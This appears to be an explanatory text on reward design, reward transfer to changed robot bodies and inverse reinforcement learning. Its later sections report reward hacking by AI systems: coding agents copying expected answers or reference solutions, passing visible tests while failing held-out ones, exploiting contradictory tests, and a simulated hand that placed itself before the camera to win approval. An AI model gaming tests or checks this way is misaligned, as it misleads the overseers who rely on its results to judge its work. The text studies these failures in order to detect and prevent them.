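Whether using the robot's memory bit breaks the rule of judging only from outside depends on how the program gets the bit's value. Suppose the bit is 1 when the robot is heading for B. If the program looks the bit up in the controller's memory, it is using a controller-internal variable. Alternatively, the robot could have a light on its back that shows green when it is heading for B and red when it is heading for A. The light is an output of the controller, like a motor command, and anyone in the room can see it. The robot's specification defines what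 the colours mean, so their meaning doesn't depend on where a particular controller stores the bit. A program that reads activations inside a large neural network has no such specification to rely on.

A displayed signal can show which part of the controller made a mistake. In the earlier example, the robot has reached A but still has A as its target. A program that receives only the robot's position punishes the move, and the learner weakens the rule "if the target is A, move towards A", even though that rule is correct. The robot's mistake was to leave the target unchanged. If the light is still red, the program can detect this mistake and punish only the part of the controller that sets the target.

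But the program should not rely on the signal alone. If it gives +1 whenever the robot moves towards the lamp that its light indicates, the robot can step back and forth at the midpoint, change the light each time, and earn +1 on every move, as much as a robot that does the task. To prevent this, the program has to punish the robot for changing the light anywhere except at the right lamp, which requires it to detect arrivals. If it can detect arrivals reliably, a reward machine can judge the moves without the signal, and the light is useful mainly for locating mistakes.

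### Starting with an unambiguous setting

Colombetti and Dorigo's alternative to signals was to let the agent learn to coordinate its behaviour in a simpler, unambiguous setting and then transfer what it had learned to the more complex one. Dividing the track would make the midpoint clearer, but moving the lamps would not. Suppose the designer builds two lanes, with junctions that send a robot leaving A into the upper lane and one leaving B into the lower. A robot in the upper lane must have visited A last, so the program can reward every move towards B there without keeping any record. In the lower lane, it rewards moves towards A.

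The robot's light sensors give the same readings in both lanes, so it still has to use its memory to choose the right direction. Once it can do so reliably, the designer freezes the controller and returns the robot to the single track. The program no longer has to judge moves at the ambiguous midpoint.

This works only if the lanes are visible to the trainer but not to the robot. A robot with a camera might learn "in the upper lane, go towards B", which would earn every reward in training but be useless on the single track. The designer also has to build the special setting and return the robot to it for any further training.

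### Replacing the controller

The remedies differ in what happens when an engineer installs a new controller:

| Remedy | Does the program still work? | What the new controller needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the memory bit directly | No | The same bit, in the same place and with the same meaning |
| Reinforcement sensor | Yes, if it could already judge the moves | An input for the last reward or punishment |
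| Displayed signal | Yes, if the signal keeps its meaning | An output that drives the light |
| Unambiguous setting | Yes, after retraining in that setting | Its own memory, and no way to sense the lanes |
| Reward machine | Yes | Its own memory, or an input for the machine's state |

By this test, the reward machine is the best default. The program needs memory, but everything in that memory comes from events an observer could see. The reward machine also requires the least of the controller, because any robot that performs a proper sequence must have a memory or get the information from elsewhere.

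A displayed signal is worth adding when the program can't observe an important event. If lamp A stands in an alcove that the camera doesn't cover, the program can see the robot go in and come out but not whether it reached the lamp, so a reward machine would have to rely on a guess. The robot can detect its arrival with its light sensor and report it with the light on its back. The designer can then put a second camera in the alcove for a sample of runs and punish false reports heavily enough that the robot gains nothing from them on average. If the robot could detect the second camera, however, it might learn to report honestly only when the camera was there.

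## Moving the program to different hardware

A reward machine can survive a change of controller, but a new body is a bigger change, since the same command may now have a different result. Someone who claims that a reinforcement program "works" on changed hardware could mean any of three things:

1. The program can retrain the changed robot. If learning continues, its rewards still lead to the target behaviour.
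2. The trained controller carries over. The robot performs the target behaviour on the new body without any more learning.
3. The program is optimal for the new body. No other rewards would make this robot do the task better.

Suppose a technician swaps the light-seeking robot's motor leads and fits faster motors, so that it can cover the five steps to the lamp in three moves. The old controller now steers the robot away from the lamp, but a program that gives +1 for getting closer and −1 for getting further away can still retrain it. However, the program isn't optimal, because it rewards the robot more for moving slowly. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that reaches the lamp in five moves earns 4.10, while one that reaches it in three earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 2.71.

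The engineering case for judging an agent by its observable behaviour supports only the claim about retraining. The distance to the lamp means the same thing on the new body, but the old commands may not suit the new motors, and the rewards may not make good use of those motors.

### Bonuses that belong to the old body

Reward transfer means using a reward function made for one agent or body to train another. It is riskiest when the reward function was learned rather than written by hand. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain an expert's recorded behaviour. Many reward functions explain the same behaviour, and some of them work only for the body that produced it.

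Potential-based shaping shows how this happens. Suppose a track has three positions, far from the lamp, middle and near, with potentials of 0, 5 and 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, a move from *s* to *s′* earns a bonus of 0.9Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). On the old body, the command "right" takes the robot from the middle to the near position, for a bonus of 9 − 5, or +4. A learned reward function may contain only the result, "+4 for 'right' in the middle", and not the formula. On the old body the two are indistinguishable. After somebody swaps the motor leads, they are not:

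| Position and command | Old body ends up | Stored bonus | New body ends up | Correct bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, "right" | Near | +4 | Far | −5 |
| Middle, "left" | Far | −5 | Near | +4 |
| Far, "right" | Middle | +4.5 | Far, against the end of the track | 0 |

The stored bonus is still +4 for a move that should receive −5. The error is worse at the far end, because the robot can push against the end of the track and collect 4.5 at every step. Starting from the middle, it earns 4 + 0.9 × 45, or 44.5, by doing this for ever. If the task itself gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends near the lamp, the robot can earn at most 10 from it. The best policy under the stored bonuses is therefore to drive to the wrong end and stay there.

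### Rewards that depend only on the state

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) looked for learned rewards without this fault. They call a learned reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. Their main theorem assumes that both rewards depend only on the state and that the old dynamics meet a condition on how states connect. Under these assumptions, a learned reward that produces the best policy under the old dynamics also produces the best policy under all others.

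The proof starts from the shaping formula. A learned reward *r′* that leads to the same best policy must have the form

*r′*(*s*) = *r*(*s*) + γE[*f*(*s′*)] − *f*(*s*)

where *r* is the true reward, *f* is some function of the state and E is the average over the next states. The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the average of *f* over the next states can't depend on it either. Fu and colleagues conclude that any two states the agent could reach in one step from the same place must have the same *f*. If such links connect all the states, *f* is the same everywhere, and *r′* differs from *r* only by a constant.

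The decomposability condition requires links to connect all the states, and a robot in a corridor can violate it. Suppose every move takes the robot exactly one step towards or away from the lamp. Each move then takes it from an even distance to an odd one or from an odd distance to an even one, so nothing links the two groups. A learned reward could then include an extra −1 for every move that starts at an odd distance and +0.9 for every move that starts at an even one. For a robot that starts 5 steps away, this adds −1 to the total whatever the robot does, so the best policy stays the same.

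A new body that can stand still breaks this balance. It can move to distance 4 and collect 0.9 at every later step, for a total of −1 + 0.9 × 9, or 7.1. Driving to the lamp for a reward of 10 is worth 6.56 − 1, or 5.56, so the robot stops one step from where it started. Fu and colleagues note that one way to satisfy their condition is to let the agent stay put in every state, provided it can get from any state to any other. The reward therefore has to come from a body that could already stand still.

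Even the leftover constant can cause trouble in a task that ends at the lamp, though it is harmless in one that never ends. An extra 2 at every step is worth 20 to a robot that never arrives and only 8.19 to one that arrives on the fifth step. The lamp reward, worth 6.56, doesn't make up the difference.

Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that a reward disentangled from all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is too strong if read literally. The shaping reward 0.9Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) depends on two states, yet by the theorem of Ng and colleagues, adding it leaves the best policy unchanged under any dynamics, as long as the program computes it from the position the robot actually reaches. Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a reward for a state and an action that has the old body's result built in, like the stored +4. Their converse is best read as a warning about rewards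 of that kind.

Fu and colleagues' algorithm, AIRL, tries to separate the part of the reward that still applies in a new body from the part that fits only the old one. A classifier learns to tell the expert's moves from the learner's, while the learner trains to make them indistinguishable. The classifier's score contains a reward *g*(*s*) and a shaping term γ*h*(*s′*) − *h*(*s*). The shaping term absorbs bonuses that are useful only during the original training, so the designer trains the new body with *g* alone. Fu and colleagues prove that *g* equals the true reward plus a constant when the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state.

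### What the old behaviour cannot show

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove a more pessimistic result for rewards that may also depend on the action and the next state. For any choice of numbers, one for each combination of state and action, some reward function has the same average as the true one for every combination under the old dynamics, and so explains the old behaviour equally well. Wherever the dynamics have changed, however, its average reward equals the chosen number.

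A robot with slipping wheels shows how this is possible. On the old body, "right" leads from the middle to the near position with probability 0.8 and to the far position with probability 0.2. The true reward is 1 for ending up near and 0 for ending up far, so the move is worth 0.8 on average. A reward of −32 for near and +132 for far gives the same average:

0.8 × (−32) + 0.2 × 132 = 0.8

If the new body reverses the two probabilities, the average of the true reward falls to 0.2, while the average of the other reward rises to 99.2. An algorithm that learns only from the old robot's choices has no evidence against the other reward. If the old wheels never slipped, the records contain no case of "right" leading to the far position, so the learned reward for that outcome could be anything.

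Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a small change in the dynamics can cause a large error. A change in a single state is enough for the rewards that fit the old behaviour to differ by the maximum possible amount on their scale. In their example, an agent on a slippery grid tries to go right and lands straight to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. A reward of −1 for landing straight to the right and +2 for landing on either diagonal averages +1, the same as a reward of +1 for all three. If the grid stops being slippery, the agent always lands straight to the right, where the first reward gives −1 and the second gives +1.

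These are worst cases. Nobody would write a reward of −32 for getting near a lamp, and an algorithm that prefers simple reward functions would probably settle on 1 and 0. Skalse and Abate accept that assumptions like this could give better guarantees. The result of Skalse and colleagues also requires that the reward can vary with the next state. The theorem of Fu and colleagues rules out such rewards, so the two are compatible. Together they show that behaviour on one body does not determine a transferable reward. The algorithm also needs either a restriction on what the reward can depend on or more data, and Skalse and colleagues suggest data from several environments.

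### Why a written outside reward escapes

A hand-written outside reward avoids the problem because nobody has to infer it from the old robot's behaviour. The programmer decides what ending up near or far is worth, including after moves the old body never made, and the program applies those values to the position the camera records. In the three-position example, it computes 0.9 × 0 − 5 and gives −5 for "right" from the first move after the swap. Writing the reward by hand isn't enough on its own, since a programmer who writes "+4 for 'right' in the middle" repeats the algorithm's mistake.

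A program that uses potential-based shaping also contains the learner's discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that learned rewards can fail completely when the discount factor changes even slightly, and a written program can fail in a similar way. Suppose the robot makes decisions twice as often in its new body. An engineer raises the learner's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 so that the robot still plans about equally far ahead in seconds, but forgets to update the 0.9 in the program.

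The program uses the negative distance to the lamp as its potential and a discount factor of 0.9, while the new robot uses 0.95. A robot 10 moves from the lamp therefore gets 10 − 0.9 × 10, or 1, for every step it stands still, which gives a discounted total of 20. Driving to the lamp earns 18.3, even with the lamp reward of 10, so the robot stays where it is. If the program also uses 0.95, standing still is worth 10 and driving to the lamp is worth 16.3. Although the program judges only the robot's position, its discount factor has to be changed to match the new robot's before training.

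### Early experiments on real and altered robots

The Milan group moved its work from simulation to physical robots, which changed the dynamics. Dorigo and Colombetti reported in 1994 that the simulation results "carry smoothly to real robots". Dorigo also studied the tools for the AutonoMouse in simulation and used that experience to build the learning system on the real robot. The real AutonoMouse succeeded despite noise and deliberate damage, which is evidence that the method can train an imperfect body. It doesn't show that a controller trained on an intact robot would have coped with the damage without further learning.

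Patel, Colombetti and Dorigo (1995) applied the Alecsys learning system to a commercial IBM 7547 SCARA arm, whose main joints swing in a horizontal plane. They used a simple simulation to work on gross motion, meaning large arm movements rather than fine adjustments. The learning system carried over from the mobile robots, but a program that rewards driving towards a lamp cannot train an arm fixed to the floor, so a new task of this kind needs new rewards.

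Urzelai and colleagues' robot is a better test of how much an engineer can keep when the hardware changes, because they added a gripper to it after 40 generations of evolution. By then the best controllers could navigate, avoid obstacles and recharge. They added one module for gripping objects and another for releasing them, and locked the parts of the controller that had already evolved. They still gave the robot points for moving straight and keeping away from walls, and added 0.5 for each object it gripped and 1 for each object it released outside the arena.

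The old skills did not carry over perfectly. The new modules disrupted the coordination between the existing ones, and obstacle avoidance no longer switched on every time the robot met an object. After about 15 more generations, the best controllers could do both the old and the new tasks. The old parts of the score were therefore still useful on the altered body, but the score also needed new parts to cover the added behaviour.

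The two new modules could share the light barrier's signal. The releasing module received the gripping module's +1 or −1 with the sign reversed.

### A damaged robot and a reward learned from videos

Fu and colleagues tested all three approaches to a changed body in one experiment: copying the old controller, retraining with a learned reward and retraining with the true one. They used a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, that had learned to run forwards. They then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. The scores are averages over five runs:

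| Method | Score on the damaged ant |
|---|---|
| Copy the old policy without retraining | −58.8 |
| Retrain with a state-only reward from an older method | −43.4 |
| Retrain with AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Retrain with the true reward | 315.5 |

The copied policy, learned by an imitation method that had been nearly optimal on the intact ant, failed to move the damaged ant forward at all. Retraining with the true reward, which Fu and colleagues had not altered for the damaged body, produced by far the best result. This is direct evidence that a program can retrain a changed robot, and that we shouldn't assume its old controller will still work.

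Agents trained on the learned reward scored only about two-fifths as high as those trained on the true reward. The older method also used a state-only reward and failed, so this restriction doesn't guarantee success if the algorithm learns a poor reward. The restriction can also lower the score on the original body. In a separate test on a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1,839.8 when its reward could depend on actions and 891.9 when it couldn't.

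With AIRL's reward, the damaged ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its two hind legs, whereas the intact ant had run sideways. A program that rewarded the old sequence of leg movements would have penalised this solution. In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues moved the wall in a small maze to block the route the agent had learned. Only the agent trained with AIRL's state-only reward consistently went round the other side.

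A designer can also learn a reward from demonstrations by several different bodies. In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) used videos of four simulated agents that each pushed three pieces of debris into a marked zone. Three of the agents were sticks of different lengths, and the fourth was round with two movable arms. Each agent provided 1,000 demonstrations. The videos didn't record the agents' commands, so the learned reward couldn't include a bonus for a particular command.

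A neural network learned to describe each image by a list of numbers. To train it, the method takes a frame from one video, finds the most similar frames in another and then looks for the best match back in the first. If it starts at frame 40 and returns to frame 43, the error is 3², or 9. Reducing such errors encourages the network to give similar descriptions to frames that show the same stage of the task, even if a long stick sweeps up all the debris together and another body collects it piece by piece. The reward is then

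*r*(*s*) = −(1/κ) × ‖φ(*s*) − *g*‖²

where φ(*s*) is the description of the current image, *g* is the average description of the final frames, and κ is a scaling factor. The agent loses less reward the more the scene looks like a finished task.

Zakka and colleagues report that a reward learned from videos also trained bodies that did not appear in them. In some cases these bodies needed fewer trials than with the true reward, which they received only at the end of each attempt. They also learned a reward from videos of people and used it to train a simulated robot arm. These results fit the suggestion that data from several environments would help, because the videos then have only the features of the task in common. But the reward depends on how the network represents a new body. An arm that blocks the camera's view of the debris could get the wrong reward even while doing the task correctly.

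### Task terms and penalties in legged robots

Reward functions for walking robots usually combine outside variables with values that depend on the hardware. The main term pays the robot for moving at a commanded speed, for example

exp(−(*v* − *v\**)² / σ)

where *v* is the robot's speed, *v\** is the commanded speed and σ determines how strictly the program treats errors. This term is 1 when the speeds match and close to 0 when they are far apart. The program then subtracts penalties, typically for large joint torques, jerky commands and joint angles far from a standard pose. These penalties protect the motors and discourage ugly or dangerous gaits.

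An engineer can reuse the speed term on a larger robot without changing it, but not the torque penalty. If the new robot is an exact copy with every length doubled, it has 8 times the mass. Its weight acts on legs twice as long, so its joints need about 16 times the torque to hold it up. Programs commonly penalise the square of the torque, which is now about 256 times as large. A penalty of 0.02 per step on the small robot becomes about 5.1 on the large one. This is far more than the 1 that the robot can earn by walking at the right speed, so the best policy is to lie on the floor.

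The engineer can reduce the penalty's coefficient by hand or express the torque on a scale that suits both robots. Dividing the torque by the robot's weight times its leg length cancels the factor of 16. The penalty for unusual joint angles is harder to convert, because a standard pose for a robot with twelve joints doesn't define a pose for one with twenty. To retrain the new robot, the engineer therefore keeps the parts of the program about the task and revises the parts about the motors and joints.

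The speed term can also be unsuitable, because a commanded speed of 1 metre per second may be a walk for the larger robot and a run for the smaller one. The reward would still teach both robots to reach that speed, but the designer may not want both to do so.

### New sensors on the same body

A controller is more likely to keep working after a change of sensors, because the dynamics stay the same. The usual obstacle is that its inputs have changed meaning or no longer exist. Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reward as Observation* by training policies whose only inputs were past rewards and actions. Colombetti and Dorigo's reinforcement sensor, by contrast, added the last reward to the controller's other inputs.

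If the reward is higher the closer the agent is to its goal, an agent in one dimension can move left and check whether the reward rises. If it does, the agent continues, and if it doesn't, the agent turns back. With more dimensions, it has to make several test moves to work out where it is, much as a navigator finds a position from distances to several landmarks. Byrd and colleagues used a recurrent network to keep track of the results of these moves, and guided its training with an expert that had the usual inputs.

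An agent performs worse without its sensors. Its policies scored 95 percent as much as ordinary ones when moving a point to a target, 66 percent when balancing a pole on a cart and 70 percent when driving a simulated racing car. In a six-dimensional version of the first task, the agent reached only 57 percent of the maximum.

Changing what the agent could observe, however, had little effect. After Byrd and colleagues altered the colours in the images, the average pole-balancing score fell from 759 to 755. The racing policy, trained on a flat view from above, also drove in a three-dimensional version without retraining, and steered a simulated Stretch robot through scans of two real buildings.

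In this case the trained controller carries over, but only because Byrd and colleagues kept the dynamics, actions and rewards the same. The agent also needs the reinforcement program while it runs, so somebody has to keep measuring how far it is from its route. Byrd and colleagues offer two ways to remove this dependence. One is to use the reward-based policy to train an ordinary policy that uses the new sensors, which came close to the best performance after 70,000 steps in the three-dimensional racing task. The other is to have a second network estimate the reward from the new images.

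They compared the second method with a more obvious approach, which was to estimate the whole state from images and give it to the old controller. Both estimators learned from 100,000 samples of the pole-balancing task. With an estimated state, the old controller's score fell from 915 to 189, about the same as random moves. With an estimated reward, the reward-based policy's score fell only from 836 to 736. The reward was a single number, which was much easier to estimate than the five numbers that described the state. All of this took place in simulation. The method also needs a reward that gives useful information at nearly every step, so a robot rewarded only on reaching the lamp would have no guidance on how to get there.

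### When the new body cannot do the task, or does it differently

Retraining can fail even with a correct program and a good learner if the new body can't do the task. Suppose the lamp stands at the top of a ramp that is too narrow for the new robot. The program gives +1 for every move towards the ramp, then 0 while the robot pushes against the sides. The reward log looks much like that of a robot that hasn't finished learning.

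Urzelai and colleagues say that the final assessment of a trained robot has to distinguish two kinds of failure. The robot may not have learned what the program taught, or the program may have taught the wrong thing. After a change of hardware, it is also possible that no controller could succeed. An engineer can often check this by driving the robot to the lamp by remote control. If a skilled operator can't get it up the ramp, more training is unlikely to help. If the operator succeeds but the program gives a low score, the rewards need to be re-examined.

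A new robot may also be able to reach the goal in a way the old one could not. The first light-seeking robot could not move the lamp, so it could only shorten the distance between them by driving towards it. A robot with a gripper can pull the lamp towards itself by its cable. An overhead camera correctly measures the shrinking distance, and the program gives +1 for every tug, because its rule has always rewarded a shorter distance regardless of whether the robot or the lamp moves.

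The designer can close this loophole by measuring the distance to the lamp's original position and stopping the run if the lamp moves. Finding such loopholes in advance is harder, but the designer can list what the new body can do that the old one couldn't, such as standing still, reversing quickly or lifting things, and work out how much reward each ability could earn without completing the task. Short test runs on the new body can then reveal abilities missing from the list.

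The program doesn't distinguish between welcome and unwelcome surprises. The damaged ant's crawl was also a new way to reach the goal, and the designers were glad of it. A rule that forbade every unfamiliar movement would have stopped the lamp thief, but it would also have prevented the ant from crawling.

### Successive language models

Suppose a company trains a language model to write code. The model receives a description of a function, writes the function, and gets a reward of 1 if the result passes a set of tests and 0 if it doesn't. The tests run the code and have no access to the network that wrote it, so the company can use the same problems and tests to train a successor with more layers, a different internal design or a different way of dividing text into pieces.

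A reward based on a probe does not carry over so easily. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that its units produce as it works. A simple one computes

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *w* is a list of learned weights of the same length and *b* is a constant. If the old model has 4,096 activations at that layer and the new one has 6,144, the old weights don't even fit. If both have 4,096, the calculation runs, but the same position in the list may represent something unrelated in the new model. The developers have to collect activations from the new model, label them, fit a new probe and check its accuracy again. Further training can also change the activations of a single model, so they may have to repeat this before there is any successor.

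The test suite has the same limits as a robot's reinforcement program. It can train the new model, but the old model's weights generally don't fit a different architecture, and the tests may not suit a stronger learner. If the successor solves all 500 problems on every attempt, it always gets a reward of 1 and has nothing more to learn from them. It may also be able to find the file of expected answers and copy them into its code, which its predecessor couldn't do. The developers would then need harder problems and a better-protected answer file, though they could keep the rest of the environment.

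## Checking that the agent learned the right thing

A language model that passes every test may have learned to write good code, or it may have found the file of expected answers. The reward log looks the same either way, so the designer needs other evidence. Similarly, a trained robot that fails may not have learned its lesson, or it may have learned a wrong one. The final assessment has to distinguish these two causes, and Urzelai and colleagues consider it more fundamental than ordinary system testing.

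### Comparing the program's score with a separate measure

The program's own score can't distinguish the two causes. A designer can do so by also measuring the task with an instrument that plays no part in the rewards:

1. Before training, define success for the whole task. For the light-seeking robot, it could mean touching the lamp's base at some point in a 30-second run, as recorded by a pressure switch in the base.
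2. After training, switch learning off and run 100 trials, using starting points and lamp positions that did not come up in training.
3. In the same trials, have the reinforcement program judge every move as usual, but don't pass its verdicts to the learner.
4. Compare the share of positive verdicts with the number of successes.

The table gives four possible results, with invented figures:

| Positive verdicts | Successes in 100 trials | Likely diagnosis | Next step |
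|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | The program taught the wrong thing | Watch the failed trials that scored well, then change the rewards |
| 55% | 38 | The robot did not learn | Train for longer or change the learner |
| 95% | 93 | The robot passes | Repeat the test after any change |
| 55% | 90 | The program punishes good behaviour | Look at the punished moves in successful trials |

A program that gives +1 whenever the light reading exceeds 80 could produce 95 percent positive verdicts and 40 successes. Suppose that in a 30-second run of 300 moves, the robot reaches the bright area in 15 moves and parks there, a few centimetres from the lamp. It then gets a positive verdict on the remaining 285 moves, or 95 percent of the total, without touching the switch. Further training would only reinforce this behaviour.

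With a program that rewards approaching the lamp, 55 percent is hardly better than chance. In the corridor, a robot that moved at random got closer on 40 of its 75 moves, or 53 percent. A robot with 55 percent and 38 successes probably reached the lamp by accident most of those times. The program may still be flawed, because nobody has yet seen how a robot behaves once it has learned what the program teaches. The remote-control test for a new body helps here too, since the program should give the operator's run a high score.

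The combination of 55 percent and 90 successes can occur when the robot has to make a detour. If it must back away 10 steps from a barrier before driving 15 steps to the lamp, only 15 of the 25 moves (60 percent) in a perfect run bring it closer. The robot may have learned the detour anyway, for example because it also received a large reward for reaching the lamp.

The number of trials matters too. With 40 successes in 100 trials, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. With 4 successes in 10, the margin is about 30 points, too wide to distinguish a poor robot from a fairly good one.

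### Deciding what counts as a high score

The cut-off between a high and a low score depends on the task. When Urzelai and colleagues trained their robot to avoid obstacles, they considered a performance level of 0.6 good. Only a robot driving forward in an environment without obstacles could have reached 1.0, because the program punished every rise in the proximity readings and a robot in a small arena can't avoid approaching walls. A designer who expected 0.9 would have concluded that learning had failed. Comparing the trained robot with a random controller and a known good one, both scored under the same conditions, is safer.

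The cut-off also matters for a robot that resumes learning only when its score drops too low, like the one Urzelai and colleagues first presented in 1998. At their example threshold of 90 percent, a robot with a score of 95 percent but only 40 successes would stop learning while it was still failing most trials, whereas one with a score of 55 percent and 90 successes would keep learning, and the punishments could spoil behaviour that already worked. When Urzelai and colleagues tested their robot with larger objects, they set the threshold at 100 percent, so learning was on almost all the time. A threshold that high keeps the robot from stopping too early, but it can't correct a program that teaches the wrong thing.

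### Coding tests that err in both directions

Researchers have made the same comparison for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from issues reported in open-source projects. A model has to change the project's code to resolve the issue, and hidden tests determine whether the change passes. The tests only scored finished models, but a company that trained a model on such tests would be using them as its reinforcement program.

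METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used the judgement of maintainers as its separate measure. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. Four of them, from three of the projects, reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed, some for poor style and others because they broke other code or did not solve the reported problem.

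METR also checked the separate measure by giving the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of them, so METR adjusted the models' results to count 34 percent approval as 50 percent. The agents had a single attempt, without the feedback a human contributor would normally get, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. The result shows that the tests accept much work that maintainers would send back, but it does not show that the agents could not have done better.

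The tests also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 82 had serious faults in the tests or the description, which is 59.4 percent of those audited and about 16 percent of the whole set. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function by a name the description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features the description had left out. In a later analysis of coding evaluations, OpenAI explained that developers write such tests to check one specific change, not to define a standard for every possible solution.

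METR found much less of this problem. Its maintainers also looked at rejected changes for 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one of them. The difference is at least partly due to the choice of problems, since OpenAI audited those that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are likely to be common among them.

A test that rejects good work can also reward memorization instead of programming skill. OpenAI found that all the leading models it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, which shows that they had been trained on them. A model that has memorized the required function name will pass where an equally good programmer who hasn't would fail.

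### Reward hacking and the robot hand

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. It is the typical failure of programs that judge an agent by its observable behaviour. A program can only reward what it measures, so it gives the same reward to any two behaviours that produce the same measurements. If the unwanted behaviour is easier to find, the agent will probably find it first. When the agent went back and forth in the corridor, the measurements were correct but the rewards were badly chosen. In other cases, the measurements leave out something important.

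OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a well-known experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. An algorithm then inferred a reward function that would explain these choices, and the agent learned from that function rather than from one written by hand for each task. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, made in less than an hour. When the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, the resulting backflip was less elegant.

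The method failed when a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. The hand moved between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping the object, and the human judges approved.

A little geometry shows why a single camera allows this. Suppose a point is *x* centimetres to the right of the camera's line of sight, *y* centimetres above it and *z* centimetres away. It appears in the picture at

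(*x*/*z*, *y*/*z*)

A hand at (2, 1, 20) therefore appears at (0.1, 0.05). A ball at (4, 2, 40) appears at the same place, although it is more than 20 centimetres behind the hand. The robot need not have planned to deceive anyone. Putting the hand in front of the ball earned approval, so the learning algorithm made that movement more likely.

The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth. The judges still relied only on what they could see, but they could now tell the two behaviours apart.

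### Agents that pass tests without solving the task

Recent studies of coding agents find the same failure on a larger scale. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made the cleanest measurement in *ImpossibleBench* by altering coding problems so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so any pass means that it has exploited the tests. They report that leading models frequently cheated, and that stronger models generally did so more often.

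Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used tasks that an agent can solve honestly. Each of their 30 tasks has two sets of tests. The agent can see and run the first set, which checks features one at a time. For a database, one test might check that it can join two tables and another that it can group rows. The held-out tests, which the agent never sees, combine the same features, for example by joining two tables and then grouping the result. The instructions require these combinations too, so a correct program should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

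Δ = *s*(visible) − *s*(held-out)

where *s* is the share of tests passed. An agent that passes all the visible tests and 60 percent of the held-out ones has a gap of 40 percentage points.

Nearly all the agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. The largest gaps between the two scores grew with task size. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, so some short tasks had large gaps and some long ones had small gaps. Giving agents more steps to improve their code did not reliably close the gap.

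Weaker models did worse on SpecBench, unlike on *ImpossibleBench*. The results are compatible because the two benchmarks measure different things. A gap in SpecBench can come from deliberate cheating, such as a "compiler" that mostly looked up stored answers to the visible tests, or from an honest failure to make the parts work together, which is less common in stronger models. Impossible tasks can't be passed honestly, so a stronger model's extra ability can only raise its score by helping it exploit the tests.

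A faulty program can also encourage reward hacking. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave three commercial coding agents 154 problems and looked for solutions that simply contained the expected answers. In 145 problems the tests were fair, and in the other nine they rejected some valid answers:

| Agent | Hard-coded answers, fair tests | Hard-coded answers, unfair tests |
|---|---|---|
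| Codex with GPT-5 | 1 of 145 | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 of 145 | 3 of 9 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 145 | 2 of 9 |

Nine problems are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the difference is large and easy to explain. If the tests reject correct solutions, copying the expected answers may be the only way to pass. A designer who finds that a program punishes good behaviour should therefore fix the program, even if the current agent succeeds anyway.

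The rates also change quickly from one model to the next. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 attempts that had passed their tests. They call a pass "unearned" if the agent did not show the ability that the task was meant to measure. They call it a violation only if the record also shows how the agent bypassed the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. On SWE-Bench Pro, another set of programming problems, they found:

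| Model | Passed tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | 24% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | 73% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 11% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.1 | 2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

In most of the violations, the model used a reference solution that was accessible in the test environment. Violations fell sharply in the newest models, but Luo and colleagues do not attribute this to better alignment, because they did not make the environments equally secure for every model. The fall is also not fully explained by the newer models passing fewer tasks. On the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, the share with a violation fell from 67 to 11 percent.

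Some unearned passes involved no cheating. One agent received full credit for writing seven working tests, even though it put them in a new file and the task required an existing one. In that case, the designer needs to make the checker stricter. If an agent can reach the reference solution, the designer needs to make the environment more secure. In both cases, an agent trained on the verdicts would learn something the designer did not intend.

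### How to count a hacked success

Even when evaluators detect cheating, the result depends on how they count it. METR summarises a model's ability by its 50 percent time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts, not how long the model can run.

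In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
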